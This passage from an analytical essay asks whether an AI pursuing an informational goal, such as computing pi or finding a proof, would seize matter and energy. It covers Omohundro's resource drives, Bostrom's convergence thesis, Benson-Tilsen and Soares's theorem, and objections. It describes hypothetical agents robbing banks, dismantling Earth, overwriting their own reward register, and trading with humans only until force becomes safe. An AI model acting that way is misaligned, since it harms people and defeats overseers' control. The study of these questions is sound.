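Both sides agree that a finite endowment allows only a finite number of irreversible operations. Sandberg and colleagues calculate the limit by dividing the available energy by the energy an erasure requires at the lowest temperature. Bennett and colleagues base it on negentropy, which is finite because a finite amount of energy in a finite space has a maximum entropy. Krauss and Starkman calculated their ceiling both ways and got 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits each time.

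For an agent that wants as many minds as possible, the answer to the dispute over waiting could change the total by many powers of ten, and any energy it fails to collect means fewer minds. An agent with a modest archive can ignore the question, because repairing the archive of 10<sup>24</sup> bits for 10<sup>34</sup> years takes only about 2 × 10<sup>54</sup> erasures. At the Landauer bound and room temperature, those erasures use less than six months of the Sun's output, so the agent doesn't need to wait for anything to cool.

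## Whether an agent with an informational goal would seek more resources

Whether an agent would try to collect all the energy within its reach depends on its goal as well as on physics. The claim that it would assumes that more matter and energy would give the agent more of what it wants.

### The case for acquiring more

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to acquire resources and use them efficiently, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains that the robot needs computing power for its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to get resources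 early, so that it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and claims that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom argues that even an agent that values only calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. Expansion would take few resources to start, because a single successful self-reproducing probe could eventually lead to the colonisation of much of the observable universe.

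Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a similar goal, and one that an agent could finish. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs more efficiently.

An agent can want matter without valuing it for its own sake. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people dig giant pit mines to get ore for the metal things they want, although evolution gave them no interest in what lies far underground. An AI that cared only about computation could similarly use matter and energy to build more processors, cool them, and launch probes to collect more of both.

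These arguments show that acquiring more resources would make sense for some agents, but they don't show how many. *AI prediction case study 5* splits Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI could end up with such drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim but says the strong one needs more assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues' premise that nearly all goals benefit from more resources is one such assumption.

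### A theorem about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of the argument in a simple mathematical model. They divide the universe into $n$ regions, each with a state $s_i$. The agent's *utility*, a number that measures how well it has achieved its goals, is a sum over the regions:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan that gives the highest utility at the end.

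The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions that needs some initial resources but returns them all and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually yield more energy than it took to make them.

Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can reach without resources from a region to which it is indifferent. If a cheap lunch in that region would supply enough resources for a plan worth more than $u$, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is because any plan that takes nothing from the region is worth at most $u$, and the agent doesn't care what the better plan does there. If the agent's utility does depend on the region, but can vary by at most $\Delta$ there, the result still holds as long as the better plan is worth more than $u + \Delta$ outside the region.

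In the "Bit Universe" example, every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but only in certain regions. Suppose a region it doesn't care about contains four bits. If a region it does care about contains 0000, the agent burns all four bits to flip the zeros. If that region contains 0111, the agent needs to burn only one bit and has no use for the other three.

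In the second case, if the agent can already achieve its goal completely, no plan is worth more than $u$, and the theorem doesn't apply. Another of their theorems still applies, but it shows only that *some* optimal plan takes resources when a cheap lunch is available. Other optimal plans may leave the region alone. Even the stronger theorem shows only that the agent takes something from the region, and a single solar panel would satisfy it.

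The model also makes acquiring resources easier than it is in reality. Extra resources never harm the agent, and because only the final state counts, it loses nothing by taking a long time to collect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can maximise utility exactly, that their agent stands outside the world it acts on, and that the model handles rivals poorly. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, counts their work among several attempts to formalise the case for power-seeking. The mathematics is sound, but anyone applying it to a real agent must still show that the agent meets the conditions.

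### Digits, archives and proofs

The pi agent meets the theorem's main condition at every scale, because more resources always allow more digits. The Sun's lifetime output would be enough to compute about 7 × 10<sup>46</sup> digits at the energy per digit of StorageReview's record, allowing for the slow rise in work per digit. The results and working memory together would take twelve times the space of the digits alone, and storing all of it at one bit per carbon atom would require less than the mass of the Moon. The agent would therefore need more energy long before it needed more matter. If it could reduce the energy per digit a millionfold, it would need about sixteen times the mass of all the planets to hold the work, and matter would be the scarcer resource.

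For the archive agent, more resources would only make the archive safer and longer-lasting. Each extra site needs only 220 grams of diamond, plus equipment, and makes the risk of losing everything to independent accidents ten times smaller.

A hostile rival, however, could destroy the sites one after another. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build stronger defences and to calculate better ways of using what it has at home. The archive agent's reason to expand therefore depends more on whether it expects an enemy than on how diamonds decay. But hiding the archive might be safer than defending it, since a large empire is easier to notice than a few kilograms of diamond.

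Whether the agent looking for a proof would seek more resources depends on how hard it believes the search is. Suppose it thinks the search will take between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>60</sup> operations, with equal probability for each factor of ten. Every tenfold increase in computation raises its chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Using all of the Sun's output instead of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would add about 23 points. Until it finds the proof, this agent therefore has nearly as much reason to expand as the pi agent.

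### Knowing when to stop

An agent that wants a thousand digits of pi could store them on a scrap of paper and switch itself off, but it might instead seek more resources to check its work. Bostrom describes this behavior in an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly in case it had made a mistake, acquiring more resources for further tests. Each test would add less confidence than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do.

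The gains from repeated checking can become extremely small. Suppose that a finished proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, and that each independent check misses an existing error one time in a million. After three checks find no error, the chance that the proof contains one is about 10<sup>−21</sup>. Almost any drawback would outweigh the benefit of a fourth check, including a tiny risk that the checking equipment would catch fire and burn the proof.

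Real checks aren't fully independent, though. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as a proof, a million runs of the same program will repeat the misunderstanding. To guard against this, it might build other kinds of checker or study its own reasoning, and nobody can say in general how much computation would be enough to remove its doubts. But it would need a specific reason to think that a galaxy of hardware could settle a question that a roomful could not. Bostrom's argument shows that a satiable goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, but it depends on extra resources having no relevant downside.

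One remedy is to give the agent a threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Herbert Simon's 1956 proposal that an agent could *satisfice*, accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An agent that needs only 99.99% confidence in its thousand digits can stop after a few checks. However, they point out that the agent could also meet the threshold by building a powerful second agent to pursue the goal without limit. To rule that out, the designers could require the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. Its goal would then include a preference about the physical world, so it would no longer be purely informational.

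### Time, cost and risk

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom is too quick to infer that something is rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

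A simple model shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose that a machine can either calculate or spend a year building a copy of itself, and that each copy can do the same. With $R$ years left before a deadline, a machine that calculates the whole time does $R$ machine-years of work. If it builds a copy first, the two machines together do $2(R-1)$, which is more whenever more than two years remain. With a deadline in 20 years, the pi agent should spend the first 18 building copies. In the last two years, the resulting 262,144 machines do about 26,000 times as much work as a single machine would do in all 20.

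The same model applies to satiable goals. A proof search that takes a million machine-years and can be divided among machines would take one machine a million years. An agent in a hurry would spend 19 years building machines, then use all 524,288 of them to finish the search in less than two more years. A satiable goal limits the amount of work but not how much hardware a hurried agent would want for it. The milk agent has no reason to build more machines because its whole job takes less time than copying one.

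Gallow considers a pi agent that must choose between continuing its calculation and taking a break to reuse humanity's atoms, and says it might prefer not to interrupt its work. That's possible if the agent wants to be calculating at every moment. If it only wants as many digits as possible in the end, it has reason to take the break, because the extra matter could let it calculate more digits later. "Calculate pi" could mean either goal, so whether the agent would seek more resources depends on which one it has.

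Some people reply to Gallow that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the drawbacks without knowing the agent's desires. But if an agent wants only digits, every drawback can be measured in digits, so its drawbacks are easier to estimate than a person's.

Whether the agent should risk expanding depends on how it values additional digits. Suppose it can either be sure of 10<sup>15</sup> digits or try to expand, with an even chance of getting 10<sup>18</sup> or losing everything. If it values each digit equally, expanding is worth 500 times as much on average. If it values each tenfold increase equally, the safe option is worth 15 and expanding is worth only 9 on average, so it should not expand.

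An agent that discounts the future exponentially could still have reason to keep expanding. Resources that it will gain in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to it now, but Bostrom argues that the same discount applies to the energy spent sending a probe at that time. The decision therefore depends on the delay between launching a probe and benefiting from it. A one-tonne probe travelling to a nearby sun-like star at a tenth of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules of kinetic energy, about what humanity uses in six hours. If the trip takes 44 years and building collectors around the star takes another century, the launch is worthwhile unless the agent discounts the future by more than about 24% a year. If the launch equipment wasted 999 joules out of every thousand, this threshold would fall only to about 20%.

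So moderate impatience wouldn't stop an agent that could build such probes from expanding to other stars, but it would make nearby resources more attractive. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't travel through space without using a lot of resources, and that powerful rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

### Efficiency or growth

Omohundro argues that agents would also try to get more from the resources they already have, because an improvement in efficiency takes resources once and then benefits the agent for as long as it exists. He expects them to make the best use of every joule, atom and bit of storage, and to shift resources between their parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in any of them.

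Even an irreversible computer working at the Landauer bound could do about 440,000 times as much computation as a Rubin site with the same power. Such an improvement can replace expansion for an agent with a satiable goal, but not for the pi agent, because the number of digits it produces is its efficiency multiplied by the energy it uses. If each joule produces twice as many digits, each additional joule is worth twice as much to the agent. The agent might improve its efficiency first because that takes fewer resources, but it would then have more reason to acquire energy.

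Energy efficiency can also increase the demand for matter. Reversible gates save energy by running slowly, so the agent needs more of them to compute at the same rate. An efficient agent might therefore do best by taking apart more asteroids for material.

Extra computers do little for goals that depend on one long chain of steps. Suppose an agent wants to apply a scrambling function to its own output as many times as possible, and there is no shortcut. Each step needs the previous result, so a second computer can only check the first. The agent would still want a fuel reserve, because a one-watt machine running for 10<sup>34</sup> years, about the earliest that protons might decay, would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 26 million years.

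### Agents that can set their own score

Omohundro's chess robot might record its wins in a *register*, a small piece of memory. If its goal were to make the number in the register as big as possible, he notes, it could stop playing chess and increase the number directly. He compares this to rats that refused food and sex once they could stimulate their own pleasure centres. Such an agent may seem to have no use for large amounts of matter and energy.

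Whether an agent would seek more resources to make the number in a 64-bit register as big as possible depends on whether a larger register counts. If it does, twenty grams of carbon, at one bit per atom, could hold a number with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> digits, and more carbon could hold a bigger one. If only the original 64 bits count, the agent can reach the maximum of about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> at once. But if it also wants to keep the number there for as long as possible, it has the same reasons as the owner of a larger archive to worry about accidents and enemies.

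Omohundro's solution is to define the goal by what should happen in the world rather than by the register. This takes more care with informational goals, because the desired result is itself a pattern in memory. A designer who wants digits of pi has to base the agent's reward on whether a stored string matches pi, not on a counter of how many digits the string has. Changing the counter then gains the agent nothing, whereas an agent rewarded for the count may change it and never calculate another digit.

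### Convergence across all possible goals

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. An independent random draw decides how much she wants each way the world could turn out, with the same average for each. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, and another towards options that allow more choices later. For example, suppose an agent, Sia, can take today's prize or wait for any of nine different prizes on later days. The chance that she likes today's prize best is one in ten, so she will probably wait. Resources often keep options open, but he warns against treating having more resources as the same thing as having more choices. A game of Russian roulette that offers survivors another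 choice after every round may attract Sia more than a safe option with no choices after it.

This is a good objection to the claim that acquisition follows from intelligence alone, but it has less force when the agent is known to have an informational goal, because the definition excludes most of Sia's possible desires. If two plans produce the same records and computations, such an agent doesn't care which of them dismantles more asteroids, which is the kind of indifference Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem requires. But the definition doesn't exclude satiable goals. An agent that only wants a particular 10 megabytes of memory to contain a particular text needs those 10 megabytes and some way to protect them.

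Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, claims that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This works for the proof agent, because more computers raise the probability of finding a proof. It works less well for the pi agent, whose goal is "as many digits as possible", because no number of digits counts as success. That goal needs an account in which promotion comes in degrees, such as an increase in the expected number of digits.

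Other philosophers question whether the agent would keep its goal long enough to carry out a plan that takes millions of years. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up its goal of computing pi isn't pursuing that goal badly, because it no longer has the goal. Gallow's analysis gives some support to the opposite view, because in many simple decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. If goals drift, long-range forecasts of expansion become less reliable, but the argument for acquiring resources now remains.

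Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses decision theory and concludes that the convergence claim about power is at least partly true but may be of limited use for prediction. The same seems true of resources. An agent has a strong reason to seek more of them if it wants an unlimited number of digits or minds, can expand easily and faces no serious opposition. We can't tell how likely an agent is to be in that position without knowing its goal.

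### Would it take what people use?

The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output and has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets. Its matter is also hard to remove. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity would take roughly 40 megajoules per kilogram, some 500 times as much as for the dwarf planet Ceres. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the physicist Frank Tipler argues that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

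They reply that an agent could take resources from elsewhere and from the Earth too. An argument that it would spare the Earth has to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. They estimate these resources at about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day, plus about 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy per square metre in living things and their remains. Over all the Earth's land, the chemical energy comes to 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules. Humanity would take about 24 years to use that much energy, but the Sun emits it in 40 millionths of a second. The biosphere would be useful to an agent that was just starting out but negligible to one with a Dyson sphere.

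The Earth is attractive mainly because an AI would start there, with mines, factories and power stations already in place. The table shows how many times the power used by the world's data centres in 2025 would have to double to match larger power supplies.

| Supply | Watts | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 5.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0 |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 8.5 |
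| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 22 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 53 |

Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would complete two-fifths of the doublings the agent needs to use the Sun's whole output, even though the Earth receives only a tiny share of that output. An agent in a hurry would therefore have reason to use the Earth first. It wouldn't have to use all of it, since a small self-reproducing factory on the Moon or an asteroid could continue the growth. If such a factory took three years to deliver and capacity doubled every year, an agent that grew only in space would have, at any later date, an eighth of the capacity it would have had by growing on the Earth first. An agent with a deadline would lose a lot this way, but a three-year delay would matter little to one that plans to calculate for billions of years.

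The agent could also harm people without wanting anything they own. If it ran enough fusion-powered computers on the Earth, their waste heat would make the planet dangerously hot. A Dyson sphere inside the Earth's orbit would block the sunlight that plants need. The agent could leave a gap for that sunlight and lose almost none of its energy, but the sphere would still give off nearly all the Sun's power as waste heat, which would overheat the Earth when added to the sunlight. To prevent this, the agent would also have to direct its waste heat away from the Earth. It could probably do so with a very small part of its resources, but an agent that cared only about digits would have no reason to use even that.

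Trade might give the agent a reason not to take resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the views of J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who expect powerful AI systems to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only as long as it gains more from trade than from force. It would therefore probably trade while it relied on people to run its power stations and make its chips. If it could later do these things itself and take what it wanted without much risk, it would no longer have this reason to avoid force.

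Whether an agent would enter a conflict over resources also depends on how much it wants. An agent with a small goal that can be fully satisfied has little to gain from a conflict and could lose everything. The electricity used to compute 314 trillion digits of pi cost $517, so an agent that wanted no more than that could pay for it without a conflict.
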